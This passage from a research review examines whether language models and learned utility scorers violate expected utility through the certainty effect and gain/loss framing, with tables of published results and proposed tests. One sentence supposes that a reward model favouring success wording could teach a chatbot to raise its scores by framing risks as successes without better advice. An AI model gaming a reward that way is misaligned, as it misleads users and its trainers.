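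The statistician Leonard Savage made consistency in such cases an axiom, the sure-thing principle. Pawitan and Lee (2021) explain in *On rereading Savage* that this principle is equivalent to von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom when the probabilities are known. Savage made the inconsistent choices when he first saw Allais's problem and then corrected them, but some philosophers defend those choices.

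The pattern alone doesn't establish that independence has failed. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) cites the philosopher Isaac Levi, who explained the same choices by allowing some options to be incomparable. That explanation could apply to a language model that has to pick between two options, but not to a scorer that gives every description one fixed number, because any two numbers can be compared. If a scorer shows the reversal, it has either violated independence or reacted to the wording.

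The certainty effect could distort elicited utilities because a plain outcome, such as receiving a kayak, is certain. When a model compares plain outcomes with lotteries, as in the study by Mazeika and colleagues, the effect would make the fitted utility of a lottery over good outcomes lower than the expected utility of those outcomes.

### Noise can imitate the effect

Cutting both probabilities to a quarter also cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter, so a noisy chooser makes more mistakes on the second choice. Suppose a model with Bradley–Terry noise takes the sure option 80% of the time, which implies a lead of 1.39 units. After the cut, the lead is 0.35 and the model takes the corresponding option only 59% of the time, even though its underlying utilities fit expected utility theory exactly. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*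 (2026) argues more generally that the usual test with paired choices is biased against expected utility when choices are random.

This kind of noise pulls a preference towards 50% but not past it. The preference among Kahneman and Tversky's subjects went from 80% to 35%, so noise is a poor explanation of their choices. The effect is well known, but the evidence for it in people is mixed. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox* cites a 2023 count that found evidence consistent with the common-ratio effect in 78% of 143 studies. It also discusses an experiment that asked people to value the lotteries instead of choosing between them, and found little sign of the effect on average, with large differences between individuals.

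### Instruction tuning and the certainty effect

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test on language models in *Instructed to Bias*. They tested whether instruction tuning, which trains a model further on instructions paired with good responses, makes it more prone to human biases. For the certainty effect, they generated 336 control choices between two risky options and 504 treatment choices in which one option was certain, with prizes from $2,400 to $5,000. The bias score is the share of treatment choices that went to the sure option minus the share of control choices that went to its risky counterpart. Kahneman and Tversky's subjects would score 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45.

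| Base model | Score | Tuned version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | 0.00 | DaVinci-002 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci | 0.00 | DaVinci-003 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | Mistral Instruct | 0.29 |
| T5 (11B) | 0.09 | Flan-T5 | 0.17 |

DaVinci-003 had also been trained on human feedback. When the prompt began with one unrelated example question, GPT-4 scored 0.20 and DaVinci-003 scored 0.43. GPT-4 had no base version available for comparison. Itzhak and colleagues concluded that tuning introduces biases or strengthens existing ones, although the rise from T5 to Flan-T5 was not statistically significant.

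How much we can learn about expected utility from the scores depends on the items, which the paper describes inconsistently. Its printed example is a true common-ratio pair, with Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities and prizes in dollars. But according to its description of the method, the treatment replaces a risky option with that option's *expected value* for sure, which in the printed example would be $750, not $3,000.

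The described method could make a perfectly consistent chooser look biased. Suppose the control offers an 80% chance of $4,000 or a 50% chance of $6,000, and the treatment replaces the second option with a sure $3,000. If the chooser's utility is the square root of the payoff, the expected utilities are 50.6 for the 80% chance, 38.7 for the 50% chance and 54.8 for the sure amount. The chooser would take the 80% chance in the control and the sure amount in the treatment, and the method would count the switch as bias.

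The researchers modelled their prizes and probabilities on the psychology experiments, so most items probably resemble the printed pair. The *Instructed to Bias* code repository includes a script that generates the items, so anyone could check this. Matching each treatment item with its control would also be worthwhile, because the published score compares two group averages, which don't show how often a model made both contradictory choices.

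Even if every item came from a true common-ratio pair, noise could explain several of the scores. A chooser that maximises expected utility apart from Bradley–Terry noise can score up to about 0.27 when the probabilities fall to a quarter of their original values. DaVinci-002, Flan-T5 and GPT-4 score below that, and Mistral Instruct scores barely above it. The tuned models gave their single most likely answer, so their noise would come from differences in wording, order and amounts.

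DaVinci-003's 0.67 is different because it implies a real reversal if the items are true common-ratio items. A share can't exceed 100%, so the model must have taken the sure option at least 67% of the time and its risky counterpart at most 33%.

The near-zero scores of the base models are also weak evidence that tuning created the effect. A model that ignores the options and always picks the last one scores exactly zero, and DaVinci almost always picked the last one in another of the paper's experiments. The researchers also measured base models by comparing the likelihoods of fixed answers, but measured tuned models by reading generated text. When they put a few unrelated example questions, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt, before each item, the base Mistral's score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as Mistral Instruct's score without examples.

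### The same training with different random seeds

Three of the same researchers, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, later reused the certainty items in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) to find out where such biases come from. They tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, and repeated every combination with three random seeds.

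| Base model | Instruction data | Certainty scores in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | −0.15, −0.02, 0.16 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.00, −0.06, −0.15 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.25, −0.01, 0.11 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | −0.07, 0.12, 0.16 |

A negative score means that the model took the sure option less often than its risky counterpart. Across 32 biases, models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data, so Itzhak and colleagues attributed the biases mainly to pretraining. The evidence is weaker for the certainty effect alone. The T5 runs average 0.09 and the OLMo runs −0.04, but scores for each base model's runs span about 0.3. The developers' tuned OLMo scored −0.13, compared with 0.00 for its base model, so tuning doesn't always strengthen the effect.

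If scenario scorers vary between training runs, two scorers trained on the same comparisons could treat certainty differently. A researcher would need to test several runs before attributing a scorer's treatment of certainty to its training data.

### Newer models

Most recent experiments ask models to choose between a sure amount and a gamble, but omit the second choice that would show whether their preferences contradict each other. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models took the gamble when its expected value was higher than, lower than or equal to the sure amount.

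| Model | Gamble higher | Gamble lower | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 6% | 26% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 9% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 54% | 57% |

The four newer models tend to choose the sure option when the expected values are equal. This could be a mild certainty effect, slight risk aversion or a way to break ties. If they strongly overvalued certainty, they would also have rejected many gambles with a higher expected value than the sure option, but apart from Claude Sonnet 4.5 they rarely did.

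Tak and colleagues tested a narrower range, offering sure amounts of $10 to $100 against gambles with a 30% to 70% chance of winning and an expected value 5% to 15% higher or lower. The certainty-favouring estimator from the illness example, which gives any probability below 1 only 80% of its stated weight, would have refused all of these gambles, because it needs a gamble's expected value to be 25% higher than the sure amount. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B switched to the gamble near equal expected value, which rules out a certainty bonus of that size. Models that answered without thinking often responded only weakly to expected value.

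The independence test in the same study doesn't settle the question either. In its printed example, one option gives a 67% chance of $30 and the other a 67% chance of $20, both with $10 otherwise, and the prompt tells the model to maximise its money. The first option is never worse, so a model with a strong certainty effect could still pass.

Stakes can also strengthen a model's preference for the sure option. When Mikaelson and colleagues attached consequences to their previously useless tokens, Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent for the coin flip fell by between 0.5 and 1.2 tokens in four of five comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol's never fell by more than 0.45. A more curved utility function would also lower the certainty equivalent.

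The one broader test, *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), mapped an older model's preferences over gambles with three fixed outcomes. The model was Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Such gambles can be plotted in a triangle with a sure outcome at each corner. Under expected utility, the lines joining equally good gambles are straight and parallel. The map resembled neither that pattern nor the one cumulative prospect theory predicts with typical human parameters. The comparison was only visual, but it suggests that a model can depart from expected utility without showing the human certainty effect.

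### Testing a scenario scorer

A scorer trained on data like ETHICS judges how pleasant a situation is for the person in it, so a suitable test could use days without pain. The researcher would score four descriptions:

- The treatment will give me 30 days without pain.
- The treatment has an 80% chance of giving me 40 days without pain, and otherwise won't help.
- The treatment has a 25% chance of giving me 30 days without pain, and otherwise won't help.
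- The treatment has a 20% chance of giving me 40 days without pain, and otherwise won't help.

A scorer violates expected utility if it ranks a sure gain of 3,000 above an 80% chance of 4,000, but ranks a 25% chance of 3,000 below a 20% chance of 4,000. The test uses only the order of the scores, so it works even if the distances between them are wrong. The same design works for elicited utilities, with lives saved in place of money. New amounts are better than 3,000 and 4,000, which models have probably seen in training.

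A single set of four options can miss the effect. If the scorer rates 40 days barely above 30, the 30-day option will score higher in both comparisons regardless of how the scorer treats certainty. A more sensitive method is to raise or lower the 40 until the two options score the same, then repeat this with both probabilities reduced by the same factor. Expected utility requires the same number of days each time.

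The table gives that number for three hypothetical scorers that value every pain-free day equally. The third scorer uses the 1992 weighting curve with φ set to 0.61.

| Both probabilities multiplied by | Consistent | Certainty-favouring | Human-like weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (30 days for sure) | 37.5 | 46.9 | 49.4 |
| 0.99 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 45.5 |
| 0.90 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 39.0 |
| 0.25 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 33.5 |

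A special bonus for certainty disappears as soon as the chance drops to 99%, while a general distortion of probabilities fades gradually. The two look much alike if only the first and last rows are compared, but the intermediate steps show the difference.

A scorer gives the same text the same number every time, so repeating the question adds no new information. The researcher should instead vary the wording of the sure option, using "will give me", "is certain to give me" and "has a 100% chance of giving me". If the matching number of days changes between these versions, the scorer is responding to the language of certainty as well as to the probability.

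A published example from Tak and colleagues suggests that such language can matter when lives are at stake. They told Qwen3-4B to act like a frightened person and asked whether it was morally better to save one life for sure or to take a gamble with a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. The model chose to save one life, citing a fear of uncertainty, although the gamble would have saved at least three.

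## Do valuations change when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses?

A treatment that helps 60% of patients fails to help 40%, so an estimator should give both descriptions the same score. Language models often respond differently to the two descriptions. In the largest recent test, stating the chance of failure instead of the chance of success changed a model's advice in about a third of cases, although it almost never changed it from yes to no. Results on the most famous framing problem are harder to interpret because the problem and its expected answers appear in the models' training data.

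### The Asian disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman published the problem in 1981. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read about the people each programme would save, and another read about the people who would die. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (Talboy and Fuller, 2023) reprints both versions, and *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022) quotes the percentages in the last column.

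| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 78% |

The two versions describe the same programmes, because saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die. Let u(n) be the utility of n people surviving. The majority choices then require:

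- Lives saved: u(200) > 1/3 × u(600) + 2/3 × u(0)
- Deaths: u(200) < 1/3 × u(600) + 2/3 × u(0)

No utility function satisfies both lines. Probability weighting doesn't resolve the conflict, because the same distorted weight for the 1/3 chance would appear in both. Under any theory that values a lottery by its final outcomes and their probabilities, the gamble should be equally popular in both groups, however much individuals differ. If the groups were alike, at least half the people would have chosen inconsistently if they had answered both versions.

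Prospect theory explains the reversal by a change of reference point. In the lives-saved version, the reference point is 600 deaths, so every outcome is a gain or no change. In the deaths version, it is no deaths, so every outcome is a loss or no change. Suppose value is the number of lives raised to the power 0.88, Tversky and Kahneman's later estimate for money, and probabilities keep their stated weight. A sure gain of 200 lives is then worth 106 and the gamble 93, so the theory predicts the sure option. Before losses are given extra weight, a sure loss of 400 lives counts as 195 and the gamble as 186, so the theory predicts the gamble. Weighting losses 2.25 times as much as gains multiplies both loss figures equally and doesn't affect the choice. With that weighting, the outcome in which 200 people survive has a value of +106 when described as a gain and −438 when described as a loss.

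All this assumes that both groups understood the sure option in the same way, which the psychologist David Mandel questioned in 2014. People may hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The gamble saves 200 people on average, so someone who expects the sure programme to save about 300 in the first version and only 100 in the second has good reason to choose it in the first and reject it in the second. Payne (2025) writes in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* that Mandel showed the effect largely disappears once researchers account for how people interpret the numbers. Other psychologists have replied that people still show the effect when the sure option is worded with "exactly". The dispute matters for language models too, because a model trained on human text could have learned the "at least" reading.

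### GPT-3 and the first chatbots

Jones and Steinhardt gave the problem to a version of GPT-3 with the word "exactly" in the sure option. They varied the population from 60 to 6,000 and the gamble's chance of saving everyone from 1/6 to 5/6. They adjusted the sure option so that both options saved the same number of people on average. They also tried every combination of order and label, for a total of 704 prompts. The table shows how often GPT-3 took the gamble.

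| Chance of saving everyone | Lives-saved wording | Deaths wording |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 11.3% | 60.0% |
| 50% | 21.9% | 46.9% |
| Above 50% | 84.4% | 93.8% |
| All prompts | 45.4% | 74.1% |

The gap between the gain and loss wordings is 49 percentage points in the range that includes the original problem, but only 9 points when the gamble will probably succeed. Adding the word "exactly" didn't remove the effect, so Mandel's reading is a poor explanation of GPT-3's choices.

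The changes down each column also give evidence of how GPT-3 used probabilities. If its utility were proportional to lives saved, the options would have equal expected utility in every prompt, and GPT-3 would take the gamble only if it gave the chance of success more weight than the stated probability. Under that assumption, GPT-3 would be underweighting small probabilities and overweighting large ones in the lives-saved wording, the reverse of the usual human pattern. It may instead have responded only to whether the gamble was more likely to succeed than to fail. Jones and Steinhardt suggest that people might also gamble more when the probability of success is high, which the original problem didn't test because it used only a 1/3 chance.

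Talboy and Fuller gave the original problem to ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard in March 2023, and again that August, adding GPT-4. Every model chose the sure programme when the text described lives saved and the gamble when it described deaths, except Bard in August, which was consistent. GPT-4 calculated that both programmes save 200 people on average but still favoured the sure one in the lives-saved version. The study records only one answer per model and wording in each session, so it gives little evidence of how reliable the pattern was.

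In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT about a medicine tested on 100 patients and asked how a hypothetical doctor would rate its efficacy from 1 to 7. They avoided the Asian disease problem because it is probably prominent in training text. ChatGPT answered 5 in all eleven trials when told that 70 patients had improved, and 4 in all eleven trials when told that 30 had not improved. Human participants, who imagined being the doctor, gave average ratings of 5.2 and 4.6.

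This experiment comes closest to what a scenario scorer does. ChatGPT gave the same trial result two different scores, with no gamble or choice involved, and the repeats rule out noise as the cause. However, the question was about a doctor's rating. If doctors are prone to the framing effect, ChatGPT could have given different scores just by predicting their ratings accurately, so the result doesn't establish that ChatGPT itself valued the medicine differently.

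### Recall of a famous problem

Suri and colleagues also found that a well-known test can quickly stop working. They had planned to use the Linda problem, in which people wrongly judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. ChatGPT consistently made the same mistake until Suri described it in a widely read social media post. The next day, ChatGPT answered correctly. The researchers suspect that further training on human feedback caused the change, but they couldn't confirm this. A model that has been trained on a problem may reproduce the human error or avoid it, and neither answer is strong evidence of how it values outcomes.

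In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tried to separate a model's knowledge of an experiment from its tendency to behave as people do in it. The framing test compared the responses of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to the Asian disease problem and to a new scenario with the same structure about an invented logistics failure. In half the conditions, the instructions told the model which psychology experiment it was taking part in, and in the rest they presented the problem as a routine task. Some prompts also began with a sentence giving the model a personality, either warm and cooperative or sceptical and independent-minded.

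Bose measured the framing effect as the share of answers choosing the sure option under the gain wording minus the share under the loss wording. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the effect was 0.72 − 0.22 = 0.50. Each figure in the table is based on about 160 answers.

| Scenario | Experiment named | No personality | Cooperative | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian disease | No | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
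| Asian disease | Yes | 0.62 | 0.56 | −0.32 |
| New | No | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.14 |
| New | Yes | 0.79 | 0.54 | −0.46 |

Without a personality, the model showed almost no framing effect until the prompt named the experiment. It then chose the sure option in the disease problem 99.4% of the time when outcomes were described as gains and 37.5% of the time when they were described as losses, a larger difference than people show.

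The framing effect grew from 0.62 on the original problem to 0.79 on the new scenario. Memorised percentages can't explain the effect, because a model recalling the published results should show a larger effect on the original problem. Another experiment in the same study did find a pattern that recall could produce. When the prompt named Solomon Asch's conformity experiment and gave Llama 3.3 (70B) the cooperative personality, Llama went along with a unanimous wrong majority 46% of the time on the textbook task but only 4% of the time on new material.

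Bose points out that the model may still be relying on a more general kind of recall. It may have learned that framing experiments are supposed to produce a difference between gains and losses, and produced one because the instructions mentioned such an experiment. Giving the problem a false label would help test this, but Bose hasn't done so yet. It is also uncertain whether the effect is larger on new material, because the study compares only one new scenario with one old one, and the effect was no larger on the new one with the cooperative personality.

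The results without a label are the relevant ones for elicited utilities, because researchers who ask a model which outcome it prefers don't normally mention psychology experiments. The near-zero effects in those conditions are weak evidence that wording doesn't matter, because the model chose the sure option almost every time in both wordings, which left little room for its choices to change. On a Bradley–Terry scale, a rise from 99% to 99.9% in the share of sure choices is only 0.9 percentage points, but it widens the utility gap by 2.3 units. That is nearly as large as GPT-3's shift of 2.5 units between wordings when the chance of saving everyone was below 50%.

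A more sensitive test would improve the gamble until the model chose it about half the time in one wording, then switch to the other wording. The sceptical personality roughly does this, because it lowered the share of sure choices to about half in both wordings when the prompt didn't name the experiment. The effect on the disease problem was still only 0.04, and on the new scenario it went in the opposite direction from the human effect. This is some evidence that the near-zero results are not just a ceiling effect. But the added sentence changes how the model chooses, and all the framing results come from one model.

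### Original scenarios and bare numbers

Payne also wrote new scenarios to prevent recall, and found large differences between gain and loss versions. The experiment tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without thinking. Each scenario offered a sure gain of 0.5 points of some quantity, a 50% chance of 1 point, or a 25% chance of 2 points, all with the same expected value. The loss versions described the points mostly as losses prevented or territory secured. The table shows how often the models, taken together, chose the sure option in the English scenarios.

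| Scenario | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

In the first three scenarios, models take more risks when outcomes are described as losses, as prospect theory predicts. In the career scenario, they take more risks when outcomes are described as gains, and in the other two, framing makes little difference. Payne concludes that the subject of a scenario determines how strongly, and in which direction, framing affects a model.

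A simpler explanation for many of these differences is that the two versions describe different situations. In the championship scenario, the score is tied in the gain version, but the coach's team trails by 15 points with two minutes left in the loss version. Half a point might win a tied game but wouldn't help a team that is 15 points behind. GPT-4o gave roughly this reason for choosing the all-out attack. In the career scenario, the loss version adds widespread layoffs, which make a guaranteed job more valuable. In the loss version of the border dispute, the neighbouring state has occupied land that belongs to the player's country. A single utility function over final outcomes could fit all of these choices, so they don't establish a framing effect like the one in the Asian disease problem.

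Payne also removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same problem in mathematical notation. The starting state was below a reference point in the loss version and at the reference point in the gain version. The difference between versions disappeared. GPT-4o answered that the three options were equally good 98% of the time, and o3 did so 100% of the time. When they had to pick one, both always picked the sure option.

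Payne takes this as strong evidence that the framing effect comes from language. However, the mathematical prompt defined value as the change in points and asked for the option with the highest expected value. This gave the models a linear utility function, so they only had to calculate. A fairer comparison would present the numbers without a story and without specifying how much each change is worth.

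By Payne's count, o3 worked out the expected values in about 85% of its military decisions, yet it still took more risks in the loss versions. The options had equal expected values, so the calculation gave no reason to prefer either one, and the wording could decide the choice. The same is true of the Asian disease problem if all lives count equally. A tiny difference in utility could therefore reverse the choice of a model that chooses very consistently. Adding gambles that are clearly better or worse than the sure option would show how much expected value a change of wording can outweigh.

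### Advice on high-stakes decisions

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, avoided most of these difficulties with a benchmark called FrameBench-HPS. It contains 240 scenarios, 60 in each of four fields: health, finance, education and careers, and legal rights. The researchers selected and refined them from a larger set drafted by GPT-5. In each scenario, a user is considering a single action, such as starting a treatment or investing $8,000 of their savings in a friend's company, and asks what to do.

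Only the sentence about probability changes between wordings. For example, the gain wording might describe a 60% chance of the treatment leading to a positive health outcome, and the loss wording a 40% chance that it will not. The neutral wording gives the estimated probability of a positive outcome. With four probabilities of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and three wordings, the 240 scenarios produce 2,880 prompts. Two people checked that each gain–loss pair described the same facts.

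Seven models answered each prompt with "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rated the action's risk from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues compared the gain and loss answers in the 6,644 groups where all three wordings had produced a valid response. The recommendation changed in 2,153 groups (32.4%), but it switched between yes and no in only 42 (0.63%).

| Model | Recommendation changed | Switched between yes and no | Rise in risk rating under loss wording |
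|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL (235B) | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

GPT-4o mini raises the average, but the other six models still changed their recommendations in about 27% of groups. The most recent of the seven is no longer a leading model, so current models may do better.

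When the advice changed, it was usually less favourable to the action in the loss wording than in the gain wording. It went from "uncertain" to "no" in 1,301 groups and from "yes" to "uncertain" in another 681, which together make up 92% of all changes. We would expect this pattern if the advice depended on an underlying score, with "yes" above one threshold, "no" below a lower one and "uncertain" in between, and the loss wording lowered that score somewhat. A moderate drop would often cross one threshold but rarely both, so the score could have changed substantially even though switches between "yes" and "no" were rare.

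Ordinary randomness can't explain these results. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 scenarios in a more conversational style and put each prompt to three of the models three times. Answers disagreed 7.1% of the time when the wording was the same and 34.3% of the time when it differed. The change of style barely changed the framing effect. Separately, three people who didn't know which wording a model had received rated 140 pairs of responses. They found that responses to the loss wording presented the action as riskier, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale, and gave more direct guidance.

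The size of the effect depended on the chance of success. The table shows how much higher the models' own ratings of risk and confidence were in the loss wording than in the gain wording.

| Chance of success | Risk | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.54 | +0.79 |
| 40% | +0.29 | +0.56 |
| 60% | +0.21 | +0.19 |
| 80% | +0.11 | −0.14 |

The loss wording raised models' risk ratings only a little when it mentioned a 20% chance of failure, but much more when it mentioned an 80% chance. The wording therefore also changed how strongly the ratings responded to probability, whereas a fixed penalty for negative words would shift them equally at every probability. Raising the chance of success from 20% to 80% lowered the average risk rating by 0.43 points more in the loss wording than in the gain wording. Researchers might therefore estimate different probability-weighting curves from prompts about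 success and prompts about failure.

The benchmark can't show which wording produces the better advice. "A positive health outcome" could mean anything from mild relief to a cure, and most scenarios don't say how much the user would gain or lose. The models have to infer these details, and they may infer a worse failure from the loss wording. That would still be a framing problem, but it would come from the inferred outcomes as well as from how the models use the stated probability.

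### Putting probabilities in one standard form

Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies on the 32 conversational scenarios. One replaced the probability statement with a standard sentence that always gives the 60% chance of a positive outcome and then the 40% chance of no positive outcome. The other kept the original wording and added an instruction to identify both probabilities and ignore whether the text described success or failure.

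| Prompt | Recommendation changed | Rise in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational | 34.2% | 0.36 |
| With the added instruction | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| With both chances in a standard sentence | 6.7% | −0.01 |

Rewriting the gain and loss versions to use the same standard sentence reduced disagreement to the level found between repeated answers to a single prompt. This was almost guaranteed, because the two versions no longer differ. The result confirms that the wording of the probability caused the disagreement, but the model is still as sensitive to framing as before. The instruction removed only about a third of the disagreement. It is a harder test because the model still has to recognize that two different texts describe the same outcomes.

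The standard sentence also always puts success first. If a model gives more weight to whatever comes first, the rewriting will make its answers consistently too favourable. Zhang and colleagues caution that consistent advice can still be bad, but they didn't report a version with failure first, which would be a simple way to check whether order matters.

Researchers who elicit utilities write the options themselves, so they can easily state every lottery in the same form. A scorer that reads ordinary text needs another program to find each probability and rewrite it in a common form, whether the writer gave a survival rate, a failure rate or a risk of default. An implicit lottery, such as "I learned that I have cancer", has no stated probability to rewrite.

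### One outcome with two utilities

Suppose an estimator scores full recovery at 100 and no improvement at 0. It scores a treatment at 68 when the treatment is described as having a 60% chance of full recovery, and at 52 when it is described as having a 40% chance of no improvement. The expected utility is 60 in both cases, so both scores are wrong unless the wording itself can be a reason to value the treatment differently.

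Averaging the two scores gives 60, so a test of the expected-utility property that used the average would find no error. But the estimator is normally given only one wording when someone uses it to make a decision. If a second treatment has a 65% chance of full recovery and its description mentions only the 35% chance of no improvement, the estimator might score it at 57. The first treatment, described in terms of recovery and scored at 68, would then rank higher, although the second is more likely to work.

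Pooling answers across wordings can hide a framing effect when researchers fit utilities to choices. In the prompts where the chance of saving everyone was below 50%, GPT-3 took the gamble 11.3% of the time in the lives-saved wording and 60.0% in the deaths wording. If each rate is treated as coming from a single repeated question, a Bradley–Terry fit puts the sure option 2.1 units ahead in the first wording and the gamble 0.4 units ahead in the second. Pooling the answers gives a rate of about 36%, which puts the sure option 0.6 units ahead. This looks like mild risk aversion, although GPT-3 was strongly risk averse in one wording and slightly risk seeking in the other. A Thurstonian fit to pooled answers can also absorb the disagreement into its variance, making it look like random noise. Averaging over the two orders of a question's options can similarly hide a position effect.

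An estimator could instead average its scores over several wordings every time someone uses it. The scores would be stable, but they would depend on the mix of wordings, and the choices themselves don't show which mix is right. If three wordings describe the treatment in terms of recovery and one in terms of no improvement, the average is 64 instead of 60.

If a reward model scores a response higher for mentioning a 60% chance of success than for mentioning a 40% chance of failure, training a chatbot to earn high scores could teach it to describe risky actions in terms of success. The average score would rise without any improvement in the advice.

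A better practice is to enter each wording as a separate option, fit a utility to each, and report the gap between the utilities alongside the variation in repeated answers to a single wording. If the gap is much larger than that variation, collecting more answers to the same questions won't correct the utility scale.

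## Do estimators represent uncertainty about outcomes at all?

A learned utility estimator usually gives one number per description, which can't show both how good the possible outcomes are and how uncertain they are. Capable language models form estimates of how likely events are, and their decisions mostly fit those estimates. It is less clear whether the utilities that researchers fit to the models' choices depend on the same estimates, because the best-known experiment on this doesn't report comparing the utilities with the estimates.

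### Four kinds of uncertainty behind one score

Suppose an estimator scores "I agreed to the operation" at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, where a successful operation is worth 90 and a failed one is worth 10. At least four situations could produce that score.

- **Probabilities stated in the text.** The description adds that the surgeon gave the operation an even chance of working. The expected utility is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 50.
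- **Unstated uncertainty about what will happen.** The description gives no odds, which makes it an implicit lottery. The estimator may have learned that such operations work about half the time.
- **The estimator's doubt about its own score.** The text names a rare procedure that hardly appears in the training data. Any score from 20 to 80 would fit what the estimator has learned, and it happens to output 50.
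- **Disagreement among labellers.** Half of the people who supplied the training labels see agreeing to an operation as a relief and would score it at 80. The other half find it frightening and would score it at 20.

Each kind of uncertainty requires different information to resolve. Once the operation is over, we know what happened to the patient, but the labellers may still disagree about how good a decision it was to agree to it. More training examples reduce the estimator's uncertainty but don't improve the odds of an operation that fails half the time. More labels measure the labellers' disagreement more precisely, but someone still has to decide whose judgment counts.

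The expected-utility property concerns only uncertainty about outcomes, whether or not the text states their probabilities. An estimator could average over outcomes perfectly and still have little basis for the utilities it averages. If it separately reported how uncertain those utilities are, it could refer the decision about the rare procedure to a person. A score of 50 alone doesn't distinguish the rare procedure from a well-understood operation with even odds.

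### An election as an implicit lottery

Mazeika and colleagues also tested implicit lotteries, such as "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028". Under Jeffrey's averaging rule, a consistent model's utility for this event should be the average of its utilities for each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by that candidate's chance of winning *if a Democrat wins*. If a candidate has a 20% chance of becoming president and the Democrats have a 50% chance of winning, that candidate's weight is 40%.

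Mazeika and colleagues report that the gap between the event's fitted utility and this average was smaller for models with higher MMLU scores. The correlation was −67.6% for these implicit lotteries and −87.4% for lotteries with stated probabilities. On a straight-line fit, MMLU score would therefore account for about 46% of the variation in error for implicit lotteries and 76% for stated ones. The researchers concluded that larger models take account of the underlying events, and do not only insert given probabilities into a formula.

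That conclusion depends on the probabilities used for the average. The text of the original preprint doesn't specify where they came from or report any check against the models' own stated beliefs. Suppose a model's utilities for three Democratic candidates winning are 1.0, 0.2 and −0.4, and it gives them chances of 60%, 30% and 10% if a Democrat wins. A consistent model would then value a Democratic win at 0.62. If the researchers weighted the candidates equally, they would expect 0.27 and record an error of 0.35 for that model.

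The choice of probabilities could also produce the trend. If the researchers used the same probabilities for every model, the more knowledgeable models would probably have beliefs closer to those probabilities. Their errors would then be smaller even if every model averaged over outcomes equally well.

The conference version of the study acknowledges a related limitation, which is that the prompts set no common starting point, so each model answers from its own default beliefs about the world. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model that believes cancer has already been cured might assign little utility to news of a cure, but they found little distortion of this kind in practice. For an election, though, models trained on text from different years may have different candidates in mind.

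The error can also be small when a model does not average over outcomes. If a model assigns every Democratic candidate a utility between 0.7 and 0.8, their average will fall in that range whatever the probabilities. A model could give the event a similar utility based only on the word "Democrat". A better test would use an event whose possible outcomes differ greatly in value, such as opening a letter containing biopsy results.

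With only two possible outcomes, researchers can also calculate the probability that the utilities imply. If the candidates' utilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and the event's is 0.5, the implied probability of each winning is 50%. But if the model gives the better candidate a 90% chance when asked, the event's utility should be 0.74. This mismatch would mean that either the model's choices don't use its stated probability, or the event's utility isn't a probability-weighted average of the candidates' utilities.

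*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes obtaining the stated probability by showing the model the evidence and the event, but no actions or payoffs. The researchers ask five times for each case and average the answers. They ask in a conversation separate from the decision, which keeps the model from adjusting its probability to suit a choice it has already made.

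They then build decisions around a chosen probability threshold. For a threshold of 25%, the model might choose between a sure 100 and a reward of 400 if the event happens, or decide whether to pay a premium of 100 for insurance that pays 400 if it happens. A risk-neutral model should choose the uncertain reward, or buy the insurance, only if its own probability for the event is above 25%. The same procedure would suit the election test, with the candidates' fitted utilities in place of the money.

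### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

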